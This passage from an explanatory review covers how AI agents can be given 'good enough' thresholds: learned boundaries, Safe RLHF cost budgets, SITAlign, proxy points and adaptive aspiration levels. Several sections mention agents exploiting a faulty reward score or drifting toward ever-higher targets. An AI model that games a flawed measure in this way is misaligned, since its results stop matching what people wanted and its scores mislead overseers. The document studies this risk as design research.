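The method learns a threshold for "good", but only as a position within a batch. The worst and best clips always get 0 and 1, however good they are, so a boundary of 0.6 has no fixed meaning outside that batch. The agent also never uses the boundary. An ordinary algorithm maximises the finished reward function, so the agent keeps trying to improve on behaviour that people have already called good. To get a satisficer, a designer would have to put the rewards on a fixed scale and keep the boundary after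 training.

Rose and colleagues also tested how much the rater's strictness matters. They used a simulated running robot's true reward to generate artificial ratings. With two grades, they tried cut-offs for "good" of 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15. The original formula worked best at 12.5. An alternative formula, which measures a clip's distance from the middle of each grade, worked best at 7.5 and was less sensitive to the cut-off. All these artificial raters would have ranked any two clips identically, but the agent learned to run better from some raters than from others. One likely reason is that a very strict or very lenient rater puts nearly every clip in the same grade, which gives the learner little information. The results come from five runs per setting, and Rose and colleagues describe the research as work in progress.

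### A separate limit for each criterion

A single score may not show which quality fell short. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people make decisions with several goals, has methods for learning a threshold for each criterion from examples that someone has already sorted. One of these methods, MR-Sort (majority-rule sorting), accepts an option if the criteria whose thresholds it meets have enough combined weight. If an option must meet every threshold, this is Simon's rule for choosing a job, which sets a minimum for each quality.

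Suppose a job seeker has sorted four offers, and the learner assumes that an acceptable job must meet at least two of three limits:

| Job | Salary in euros | Commute in minutes | Days of holiday | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | 20 | 20 | Acceptable |
| B | 38,000 | 25 | 30 | Acceptable |
| C | 52,000 | 60 | 22 | Not acceptable |
| D | 36,000 | 30 | 24 | Not acceptable |

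A salary of at least 45,000 euros, a commute of at most 40 minutes and at least 25 days of holiday are limits that reproduce all four verdicts. Job A meets the salary and commute limits, B meets the commute and holiday limits, and C and D meet only one each. But limits of 55,000 euros, 28 minutes and 20 days also reproduce the verdicts. To decide between these two sets, the learner could ask about a job that pays 50,000 euros with a 35-minute commute and 18 days of holiday, because it meets two limits in the first set and none in the second.

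In practice, the weights and the size of the required majority are usually unknown as well, and people sort inconsistently. The learner then searches for the combination of limits, weights and majority size that reproduces the most verdicts, which takes a lot of computation when there are many examples. The resulting limits are in euros, minutes and days, so a designer can read, question and change them. MR-Sort also ignores how far an option exceeds a limit, so an agent that used it would gain nothing from raising a salary from 60,000 euros to 90,000. But somebody must first list the criteria and measure them, which is easy for a commute but much harder for the tact or honesty of a written answer.

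### A learned boundary with a chosen budget

Language models made the problem of separate criteria urgent, because a helpful answer can be harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. The workers also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

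The safety labels give the cost model its zero point. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0, and treat each label as a judgment that the real answer is more harmful ("unsafe") or less harmful ("safe") than the imaginary one. An answer with a cost of 2 should be labelled "unsafe" about 88 per cent of the time. The method is the same as in the four-answer example, except that the learner fits the scores and the threshold together.

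They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on cost, using a constrained decision process like the courier's. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of 0 or less. Since that is hard to guarantee, they limited the average instead:

$$\text{average cost}+d\le 0$$

People's labels determine what a cost of 0 means, but the researchers chose d. Setting d to 1 instead of 0 would require the average cost to be −1 or lower. As with any soft constraint, enough harmless answers can make up for a very harmful one. The crowdworkers said which answers were unsafe, but nobody asked them how often an unsafe answer would be tolerable. The researchers in effect decided that by choosing d.

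Some later work no longer learns the boundary from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the constraint will hold, and counts any answer with a cost above 0 as harmful. But its cost model is trained only on comparisons, which would fit just as well if every cost were 2 points higher, and many answers that now count as harmless would then count as harmful. Because the training data don't determine where zero should be, a guarantee of staying below it is less meaningful.

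### The score at which true quality starts to fall

Another way to set a threshold is to find the "proxy point", the score beyond which optimising the proxy further does harm. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as constrained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The researchers first let an agent maximise the reward model's score without constraints, and track its quality using a stronger "gold" model. Suppose that as the score goes from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, the gold model's rating goes from 5 to 7, 6 and 3. The proxy point is then about 4. The researchers repeat this several times and keep the most cautious estimate.

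In the final training run, the agent's objective is to stay close to its original behaviour, with the condition that the reward score reaches the proxy point. This makes the method closer to true satisficing than Safe RLHF, which still trains its agent to maximise helpfulness.

However, the threshold doesn't represent what anyone considers good enough. People might be content with a score of 2, or might find even the best achievable answers unacceptable. The method also needs an evaluator that stays reliable where the reward model fails, and a team that has one would need a reason, such as cost, not to train on it directly. The method does counter the argument that nobody can know in advance where optimisation turns harmful, because the researchers find that point by going past it in trial runs, relying on the gold model to detect when they have.

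### Thresholds during text generation

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) explicitly apply Simon's idea to language models. Their method, SITAlign, maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. It works while the model is writing and leaves the model unchanged, so a developer could use a different threshold for each user or task.

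To show that a threshold makes sense, Chehade and colleagues generated answers to prompts from a safety dataset and scored their harmlessness with an existing reward model. The scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins, put 20 answers in each, and asked the language model GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged a larger proportion harmless as the score rose, and about 90 per cent of those scoring −12 or more. Chehade and colleagues conclude that there is little need to push the score higher once it is above −12.

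This links an arbitrary score to an absolute judgement, which comparisons don't provide. But the sample is small. Two of the six bins are above −12, so the 90 per cent figure rests on about 40 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 per cent. The judgements also came from GPT-4, although Chehade and colleagues suggest that human feedback could refine the threshold. Above all, a developer can use the calibration to estimate what proportion of answers will be harmless at each threshold, but not to decide what proportion is enough. The data give no reason to choose 90 per cent over 99, which would need a stricter threshold.

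SITAlign applies the threshold one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word:

1. The language model proposes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each one, the program estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be, by letting a baseline model complete the text.
3. It calculates how much weight harmlessness needs for its expected score to reach the threshold. If the threshold wouldn't otherwise affect the choice, the weight is zero.
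4. It picks the next token at random, favouring those that the language model considers likely and that have a high weighted score.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. "Sure" leads to an expected helpfulness of 8 and harmlessness of −20, while "Sorry" leads to 3 and −4. With a harmlessness threshold of −12, the program can choose "Sure" at most half the time, because the average of −20 and −4 is −12. If the language model considers both tokens equally likely and the program weights helpfulness at 1, an even split requires a harmlessness weight of about 0.31. The answers then meet the threshold on average, even though half of them start with "Sure", whose expected harmlessness is well below it. The program applies the threshold again at the next token and may be able to raise the answer's harmlessness, but no single answer is guaranteed to reach −12. The program also approximates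 the weight to save time.

The experiments covered three pairs of qualities: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and the quality of a summary with its faithfulness. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. SITAlign did better on the main quality than MOD, an earlier method that maximises a weighted combination of both qualities. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher in the harmlessness task and about 10 per cent higher in the humour task. MOD did better on the secondary qualities, as expected of a method that keeps optimising them. When the researchers raised the threshold, the secondary quality improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

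Chehade and colleagues set these thresholds themselves instead of having the agent learn them. They chose values at which answers would win or tie against the baseline half the time on the secondary quality: −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. Half is a convenient standard for comparing methods, but it doesn't come from users. SITAlign also satisfices only on the secondary qualities. It maximises helpfulness, its main goal, so like the courier who maximises earnings within a limit, it can still exploit a faulty score for that goal. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing would reduce this kind of over-optimisation.

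### Choosing budgets in 2026

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, take up the same problem with a simpler procedure. Their program generates several complete answers and returns the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward}-\lambda\times\text{cost}$$

The designer specifies a budget for the average cost, and the program finds the λ that meets it by testing values on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search works. The designer no longer has to guess how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth, but still has to choose the budget. For one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers tried a range of budgets:

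| Budget | λ | Average cost achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

A budget of −3 has no effect, because the answers' average cost is already lower, and a budget of −5 is impossible to meet. The useful values fall in a narrow range that a designer could find only by experiment. Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for this model because its average cost was already low, and 0.8 for another, Qwen-2.5-3B, because it needed a more permissive limit. The budgets therefore reflect what each model could do. Since the cost model learned only from comparisons, neither number corresponds to an amount of harm that anyone judged acceptable.

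Their results also raise doubts about using a general-purpose language model to set thresholds. Changing λ had a clear effect on both helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by separate reward and cost models, but very little effect on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of them. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models' scores, so both of its ratings seem to reflect something like overall quality. Such ratings can't provide separate thresholds for helpfulness and harm. Chehade and colleagues used GPT-4, which may distinguish the two better, but they relied on it both to calibrate the threshold and to measure the results.

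### Whether asking changes the standard

Human judgements may depend on how researchers ask for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a delivery game in which a vehicle collects coins and tries to reach a destination. All the participants learned the same scoring rules and then compared pairs of short routes. There are at least two sensible ways to compare them, by the points earned along each route or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible play. A route that picks up a coin and ends far from the destination may earn more points than one that heads straight for the destination without yet reaching it, even though the
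 driver's decisions were worse.

In one experiment, the interface showed participants either the points or the shortfall for each route. Nobody told them to use these figures, but their choices shifted significantly towards the figure they saw, compared with a control group's. Training people to use one of the two methods also worked, but training in the harder method, judging decisions, had no clear effect when participants moved on to a different game.

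Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't have a significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a third wording was meant to direct attention to expected results but shifted choices significantly towards judging decisions. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But the unintended result suggests that designers can't always predict how a change of wording will affect choices.

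Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful, because a learner can recover people's goals better if they answer in the way its model assumes. It is more of a problem for a threshold. The experiments involved only comparisons, and the scoring rules provided a fixed standard for checking the answers, but there is no such standard for "acceptable". If people become stricter when asked "Would you send this to a customer?" instead of "Is this acceptable?", the learned threshold rises by the same amount, and comparisons can't reveal the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people overrode their own judgements because they knew their answers would train an AI system and wanted to instil certain norms in it. A threshold learned from such people would reflect what they want from machines, which may differ from what they accept in everyday life.

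Judgements that depend on the wording of the question can still be useful. A designer could ask the same question in several ways and see how far the threshold moves. If it goes from 1.5 to 1.6, the wording hardly matters, but if it goes from 1.5 to 3, the designer is partly choosing the threshold by choosing the question, and should pick the wording that best matches how people will use the system.

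### Raters with different thresholds

So far, raters have mostly shared one threshold, but suppose that 60 per cent accept any answer scoring at least 1 and the other 40 per cent insist on at least 4. A learner that follows the majority will set the threshold at 1, so an answer scoring 3 will pass even though 40 per cent of raters reject it. If the proportions were reversed, the threshold would jump to 4, even if no individual rater had changed their mind. If all the raters ranked the answers alike, their comparisons would be the same in both cases.

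Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, represent disagreement explicitly. Their model gives each answer a mean score and a spread, and assumes that raters' opinions of the answer follow a normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because adding a constant to every mean or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor doesn't change the predicted comparisons. Fang and colleagues prove that two absolute cut-offs are enough to determine them, for example one between "bad" and "normal" and another between "normal" and "good".

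If the cut-offs are at 0 and 1, the model converts the proportion of raters who put an answer above each one into a number of standard deviations, z₁ and z₂. Then

$$s=\frac{1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=s\,z_1$$

For example:

| Answer | Raters who call it at least "normal" | Raters who call it "good" | Mean | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

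The model predicts that about 69 per cent of raters will prefer X to Y, so an agent that maximises the mean score will choose X. But 16 per cent of raters consider X bad, compared with 2.3 per cent for Y. If the designer requires at least 95 per cent of raters to find an answer normal or better, only Y qualifies. Someone still has to choose the 95 per cent, but people can understand and debate that figure, unlike a budget of −4.

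Fang and colleagues' method beat the alternatives on four datasets that contain disagreements. However, the existing datasets had no suitable absolute labels, so the researchers created them from the scores of other reward models or language-model judges. They placed the cut-offs at fixed percentiles. Cutting at the 30th and 70th percentiles, for instance, would label 30 per cent of the answers "good" even if people would reject all of them. The experiments therefore show that anchors help a model to represent disagreement, but not that the model has learned the threshold people would set.

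An agent that serves one person at a time can use a separate threshold for each user instead of a pooled one. If people differ only in how strict they are, the agent can learn the scores from everyone's comparisons and then only needs to estimate each user's threshold. About 16 yes-or-no judgements on answers close to that threshold would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5 on the scale of the four-answer example. If people also disagree about which answers are better, the agent would need to learn separate scores as well, which takes far more data.

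## Thresholds that adjust to the agent's own results

Asking people whether a result is acceptable takes up their time, but an agent gets its own results for nothing. It could set its threshold from those, as Simon's house seller does when he moves his acceptance price after watching the offers come in. The simplest rule moves the threshold part of the way towards each new result:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A+a(r-A)$$

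Here A is the aspiration level, r is the latest result and a is the speed of adjustment, between 0 and 1. The equation that described Lant's teams reduces to this one when its constant is zero and the old aspiration carries over in full.

Suppose an agent has learned from people that 5 is good enough, and its work always yields 8. With a speed of 0.2, the threshold rises from 5 to 5.6, 6.08 and 6.46 after the first three results. Each result shrinks the gap between the threshold and 8 by a fifth, so the threshold reaches 7.68 after ten results and 7.97 after twenty. If the threshold had started at 11, it would have fallen to 8.03 after twenty results. Either way, the threshold converges to what the agent currently achieves.

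*Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) describes a threshold that is a weighted average of the agent's starting value and its past pay-offs. After n results, the starting value has a weight of (1 − a)ⁿ, where a is the speed at which the threshold adjusts. If the agent learned its starting value from people, a speed of 0.2 reduces the weight of what they taught it to 11 per cent after ten results and 1 per cent after twenty. A lower speed only delays this decline. At 0.01, the weight takes about 230 results to fall to 10 per cent.

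### How a ratchet forms

The rising threshold has no effect on the agent's behaviour if its results never vary, because a constant result of 8 always meets a threshold just below 8. It can have an effect when results vary and the agent searches after every shortfall. In the S-algorithm, the version that Crandall and Goodrich study, the agent repeats its last action if the result met the threshold. Otherwise, it picks at random from all its actions, including the last one.

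Suppose the agent has two options. X yields 6 or 10 with equal probability, and W yields 10 or 14. The agent starts on X with a threshold of 5.

| Threshold | Results from X that fall short | Results from W that fall short | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 | None | None | Stays on X |
| Above 6, up to 10 | 6 | None | Leaves X sooner or later, then stays on W |
| Above 10, up to 14 | 6 and 10 | 10 | Keeps switching, but uses W two-thirds of the time |

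At first every result from X is good enough, but the results average 8, so the threshold soon rises above 6. A 6 then counts as a failure, although X is doing no worse than before, so the agent searches, finds W and stays there until the threshold passes 10. If the threshold adjusts slowly, it ends up at around 10.7, the average result of using W two-thirds of the time and X one-third. With the threshold fixed at 5, the agent would have stayed on X permanently.

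Success raises the threshold, so ordinary bad luck starts to count as failure. Failure sets off a search, and any better option the agent finds raises the threshold again. The result is upward drift, an unintended rise in the threshold. If W disappeared, the threshold would fall back towards 8, but it wouldn't return to 5 because nothing in the rule refers to the original value.

Whether the drift is harmful depends on why W scores better. If W is a better way of doing the job, people gain from it. But W may score 14 by exploiting a flaw in the measure. With a fixed threshold of 5, the agent would have had no reason to look for W.

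### Unequal speeds

A threshold can drift upward without a better option if it moves faster after success than after failure, as some people's goals do. Suppose X is the only option, and the threshold's speed is 0.3 upward and 0.1 downward. The threshold then balances at 9, where a 10 adds 0.3 and a 6 subtracts 0.3. This is higher than X's average result of 8.

In general, the threshold balances where the upward speed times the average excess equals the downward speed times the average shortfall. The balance therefore depends on how much the results vary:

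| Results, equally likely | 0.3 upward, 0.1 downward | Equal speeds | 0.1 upward, 0.3 downward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 or 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 or 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

If an agent's threshold rises faster than it falls, the agent becomes more demanding when its results become less predictable, even if their average stays the same. Under the Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule, an agent with a threshold of 9 and an average result of 8 would be permanently dissatisfied. A designer can avoid this by making the threshold fall faster than it rises. The agent then has some slack, but the amount depends on the noise in its results, not on what people asked for.

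### From satisficing to optimal choice

Simon suspected that an adapting threshold might eventually lead to optimal behaviour. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) proves a version of this for an agent that chooses repeatedly from a finite set of options. Each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance, and the agent doesn't know the distributions.

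The agent adds up r − A over all past uses of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Risk-sensitive Satisficing uses the same running total. When the threshold changes, the agent re-evaluates its old results against the new one, so an outcome that once seemed disappointing may later seem satisfactory.

Gilboa and Schmeidler call an adjustment rule "realistic" if it moves the threshold towards the best average result among the options tried so far. An agent with a realistic rule can still stay with a worse option. Suppose X always yields 8 and W always yields 12. An agent that starts on X with a threshold of 5 builds up a positive balance for X, while the untried W stays at zero. The threshold rises towards 8 but never passes it, so X's balance stays above W's and the agent never tries W.

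The agent must therefore also be "ambitious", and there are two ways to achieve this. One is to start with a high threshold. If the threshold starts at 20, X falls short by 12 and W by 8. Like a dissatisfied Risk-sensitive Satisficing agent, the agent would divide its trials in inverse proportion to these shortfalls and use W 60 per cent of the time. As the threshold falls towards 12, the best average the agent has found, W's share rises to 83 per cent at a threshold of 13 and 98 per cent at 12.1. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a high enough starting threshold can make it as close to certain as desired that the agent will choose the best option almost all the time in the long run. But how high the threshold must be depends on the payoff distributions, so nobody can be sure in advance that a given number is high enough.

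The other way is to raise the threshold now and then to a fixed amount above the best average so far. The raises must continue forever but become so rare that their share of all trials shrinks to zero. For example, they could happen on trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1 per cent of the first 10,000 trials and 0.1 per cent of the first million. When such a raise sets the threshold at 9, the agent that was content with X finds it unsatisfactory and eventually tries W. With this rule, the agent chooses the best option almost all the time in the long run with probability 1, whatever the distributions and the starting threshold. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that continuing to raise the threshold matters more than starting with a high one.

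A high threshold that doesn't adjust to the agent's results also fails. If the threshold stays at 100, X falls short by 92 and W by 88, and the agent uses W only 51 per cent of the time.

This result is useful to designers who want good performance without knowing the pay-offs, but it's a warning to those who want a threshold to limit optimisation, because the agent ends up making the same choices as a maximiser. Learning the starting threshold from people wouldn't change this if every starting threshold leads to the same long-run behaviour.

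The proof covers only the long run and gives no figure for how long convergence takes. It also treats the options as unrelated, whereas a seller who has tried a price of 20 dollars can roughly predict the result at 20.01. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that a similar result generally fails when the agent uses its experience with one option to judge similar ones, although Gilboa and Schmeidler had expected it to hold. If the measure of similarity is a concave function, the agent ends up choosing only options at the edges of the range. Changing the shape of the function and the adjustment rule can restore the result. Whether an adapting threshold turns a satisficer into a maximiser therefore depends largely on the rest of the algorithm.

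### When adapting helps and when it harms

*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studies a different choice rule. The agent becomes more likely to choose an option after a result above its aspiration level and less likely after a result below it. The aspiration level moves towards the results the agent experiences. This adjustment can improve long-run performance, because an agent with an unreachable aspiration would otherwise be dissatisfied with even its best option. But it also causes lasting departures from the best choice through probability matching.

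*Probability matching and reinforcement learning* defines probability matching as choosing an action as often as that action turns out to be the best one. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 on each trial and the other gives 0, and the left button is the rewarded one 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always presses the left button wins on 70 per cent of trials, while a probability matcher, who presses it 70 per cent of the time, wins on only 58 per cent.

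An aspiration level can produce this pattern. Suppose the aspiration is between 0 and 1, so that every win is a success and every loss a failure. After a success, the agent moves its probabilities a tenth of the way towards the button it pressed, and after a failure, a tenth of the way towards the other button. In both cases it moves towards the button that paid. Since the left button pays 70 per cent of the time, the agent's probability of pressing it averages 70 per cent in the long run. An aspiration that follows the agent's results always stays between 0 and 1, so the agent continues to treat each loss on the better button as a failure and move towards the other one.

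DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, attribute the contrast between Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent and Börgers and Sarin's to the choice rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent always takes the option with the highest balance, while Börgers and Sarin's only shifts its probabilities of choosing each option. DellaVigna and LiCalzi's agent picks the option most likely to meet its target, which it sets to the average of all its past results. They prove that if each option's results are symmetrically distributed around their average, the agent eventually chooses the option with the highest average.

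For example, suppose an agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one, both with normally distributed results. The safe option averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the risky one averages 7 with a standard deviation of 4. If the target is 10, the agent chooses the risky option, because it has a 23 per cent chance of reaching the target and the safe one has only a 2 per cent chance. But the risky option yields 7 on average, which pulls the target down. Once the target falls below about 8.3, the safe option becomes more likely to meet it, and the agent switches. The target then settles at 8.

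The assumption of symmetry is important. Suppose one option yields close to 8 every time, while another yields 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. An agent with a target of 8 has about an even chance of meeting it with the steady option and a 10 per cent chance with the other, so it stays with the steady one and keeps a target of about 8. The example with a target of 10 also shows that an overambitious threshold can make an agent take risks that nobody wanted, as well as waste effort, until the threshold comes down.

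### Two agents that adapt to each other

A threshold that follows experience can lead to cooperation when the results depend on another agent. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied pairs of satisficers in repeated games where each player has two actions, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a typical version of that game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

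Each player keeps its action if the pay-off met its aspiration. Otherwise it may switch, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. Each player's aspiration moves towards its own pay-offs, with occasional random changes called trembles. Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations update slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

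Suppose both players have been defecting and their aspirations have settled at the payoff of 1. They are satisfied, so nothing changes until a tremble raises one player's aspiration to 1.5. That player tries cooperating and gets 0 while the other gets 4. When the first player goes back to defecting, both receive 1 again, but the other player's aspiration has meanwhile risen above 1. Now both are dissatisfied, and only mutual cooperation would satisfy them both. Once they happen to cooperate at the same time, they keep cooperating, and their aspirations rise towards 3.

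Slow updating protects this outcome. If a tremble later leads one player to defect, the other will probably retaliate and both will get 1, but their aspirations will still be near 3, so they are likely to return to cooperation before their aspirations fall to 1. With fast updating, they might settle for mutual defection. Upward drift helps here, since two agents with thresholds fixed at 1 could go on defecting forever.

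Initial aspirations can matter too. Kim (1999) proves in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games* that players whose interests coincide reach the best outcome if their aspirations start close enough to it and adjust slowly enough. Crandall and Goodrich remove this dependence with SALT, a version of the S-algorithm that learns where to set its aspiration when it trembles. They prove that in the long run SALT earns nearly as much as its most cautious single action would guarantee, whoever it plays against. Against itself, it reaches efficient or nearly efficient outcomes in most games.

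Efficient outcomes can still divide the gains equally or unequally. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) studies a game in which a proposer can offer an equal split, which gives both players 2, or demand 3 and leave 1 for the responder. If the responder rejects the unequal offer, both get nothing. Without trembles, the players can get stuck in any of these outcomes, including permanent disagreement. With rare trembles and slow updating, they nearly always agree, but the division depends on how the trembles are distributed. In a simulation with an updating speed of 0.2 and a tremble about once in twenty updates, they split equally 62 per cent of the time, split unequally 37 per cent of the time and failed to agree about 1.5 per cent of the time.

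Napel also found that players did better if their aspirations adjusted more slowly and trembled more often or more widely. An upward tremble can lead a player to challenge an unfavourable split and win a better one, while the other player usually doesn't notice a downward tremble and so can't exploit it. If developers selected bargaining agents by their earnings, they might therefore favour agents whose thresholds adjust slowly and tremble often or widely, even if the users would have been content with an equal split.

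Thresholds may also fail to settle. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) simulated managers who worked on connected parts of one problem and adjusted both their aspirations and the number of options they would examine. As the parts became more interdependent, the managers searched intensively and their aspirations oscillated, sometimes falling below zero. An aspiration in this model is the improvement a manager requires, so a manager with a negative aspiration would accept a change for the worse.

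### Lowering an unreachable threshold

An adjustment rule can also start from a threshold that someone supplies and change it only when the evidence shows it can't be reached. Shinriki and colleagues used such a rule in 1,000 runs of their experiment with eight options, which paid either 0 or 1, and an unreachable threshold of 1.0.

With the threshold fixed, the agent never settles on one option. For instance, if the eight options' success probabilities were evenly spaced from 1/9 to 8/9, it would choose the best option only 37 per cent of the time and lose about 0.22 per trial compared with always choosing it. A version of the rule that chooses options at random, with probabilities based on their shortfalls, did almost exactly as badly.

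The adjusted version recalculates the threshold at every step:

1. Find the leader, the option with the highest average so far.
2. For each rival, calculate how likely its results would be if it were really as good as the leader, and divide this by how likely they are given its own average. Call this ratio τ. It starts near 1 and shrinks as evidence against the rival builds up.
3. Calculate a candidate threshold for each rival from the formula below.
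4. Use the highest candidate, unless it exceeds the original threshold, in which case use the original.

$$\text{candidate}=r_{\text{leader}}+\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,(r_{\text{leader}}-r_{\text{rival}})$$

Suppose there are only two options. The leader has succeeded on 70 per cent of its trials and the rival on 50 per cent. The last column shows how often the agent would choose the leader in the long run if the threshold stayed at that level.

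| Trials of the rival | τ | Adjusted threshold | Leader's share of trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 (the original) | 63% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 71% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 99% |

After four trials, the rival might still be the better option, so the threshold stays high and the agent explores. After fifty trials, the rival is very unlikely to be better, and the threshold drops to just above the leader's average. With eight options, one rival that the agent has hardly tried is enough to keep the threshold high.

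In the simulations, the agent that lowered its threshold in this way had less regret than both SAT-UCB+ and the agent with a fixed threshold of 1.0. It also had less regret than SAT-UCB+ when the original threshold was midway between the two best options.

However, Shinriki and colleagues have no guarantee for the adjusted threshold. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's ceiling on regret applies only if the threshold lies between the two best pay-offs, and the adjusted threshold may fall outside that range. Every adjustment also changes every option's balance, which the argument for a fixed threshold doesn't cover. The formula borrows an idea from a maximising algorithm called IMED, but IMED's guarantees apply only to its own way of choosing options. The tests covered only rewards of 0 or 1 and options whose pay-offs never changed.

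This rule can't produce the ratchet described earlier, because the threshold never exceeds its original value. It may rise again if the evidence changes, but only up to that limit. How well this limit protects depends on the original number, and Shinriki and colleagues list as a limitation that this number comes from outside the model. A limit of 1.0 gives no protection when no option can exceed 1. The adjusted threshold also always stays above the best average found so far, so the agent comes to concentrate on whatever scores highest. When people ask for more than is possible, the agent ends up acting like a maximiser and is as exposed to a faulty score as SAT-UCB.

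### A second learner for the threshold

Some of the same researchers have worked for years on how an agent should get its threshold. In *Improvement of reinforcement learning with satisficing and online update* (2015), Kohno and Takahashi trained a simulated gymnast to swing around a high bar by bending and straightening at the waist. They used the same threshold for all 840 situations the gymnast could be in, 4.5, which they had found by experience. The agent learned without random exploration but ended up with less reward than an earlier method. They suspected that 4.5 was not a very good threshold and left open how an agent could acquire a better one.

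Nakamura, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning for Satisficing Levels in Target-Oriented Exploration*, propose using two reinforcement learners, one that tries to reach the current threshold quickly and another that adjusts it. They compare this to the way people take up a new activity, mastering the basics before aiming for an intermediate or advanced level. The second learner's task is comparatively simple because it chooses only one number. Earlier methods for adjusting the threshold worked only in bandit problems, while Nakamura and colleagues designed theirs for controlling movement.

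The behaviour of such a pair of learners depends on what the second one is trained to do. If it is trained to find the target that leads to the most reward, the pair maximises reward and uses the threshold as a tool. Nakamura and colleagues report that in bandit problems, Risk-sensitive Satisficing with an adjusted goal matches the performance of Thompson Sampling, a standard maximising algorithm. That suits a designer who wants reward, but it also means the threshold no longer limits the agent's pursuit of reward. A designer could instead reward the second learner for choosing targets whose results people judge acceptable. It would then learn from the kind of yes-or-no ratings that locate a threshold on a reward model's scale, not from the agent's own success.

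### What is feasible and what is enough

An agent's own results are useful evidence of what it can achieve, because an unreachable threshold causes endless exploration and people often don't know what is possible before the agent has tried. But suppose two households have identical robots that do the same work and average a score of 8. One household would be happy with 5, and the other needs 9. An averaging rule gives both robots a threshold of 8, which is too demanding for the first household and too lax for the second. More experience doesn't help, because both robots have the same experience.

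A designer can keep the two kinds of information separate by never averaging the number learned from people with the agent's results. The agent then uses experience only to estimate the best it can do. In the first household, it leaves the threshold at 5, although it estimates that it could achieve 8. In the second, it finds that it can't achieve 9. Shinriki and colleagues' rule would then lower the threshold automatically, but whether 8 is enough depends on the job. A household that wanted nine shirts ironed by Monday may be content with eight, while one that needs a shelf to hold nine kilograms can't use a shelf that holds eight. The robot's past results are the same in both cases, so it would have to ask the household whether 8 is enough.

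## Whether continued training raises a learned threshold

Suppose a coding model has learned from recordings of programmers at work to stop revising when a program is good enough. Its threshold exists only as a tendency in its weights to submit some programs and revise others, so there is no stored number that a designer could keep fixed as the model learns from its results. An observer can estimate this effective threshold from which programs the model submits and which it keeps revising. But further training changes the weights, and the threshold may change with them even if nobody intended it to.

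Suppose program quality is scored from 0 to 1, and a model has learned from people to submit a program once it reaches about 0.7. Its developers then keep training it with reinforcement learning to make it a better programmer. The threshold could drift upward because the reward is always higher for better programs, because training compares the model with a reference point that moves as it improves, or because the people rating its work become stricter. Any of these can make an answer that used to count as good count as poor, but they need different remedies.

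### A reward that always pays for more

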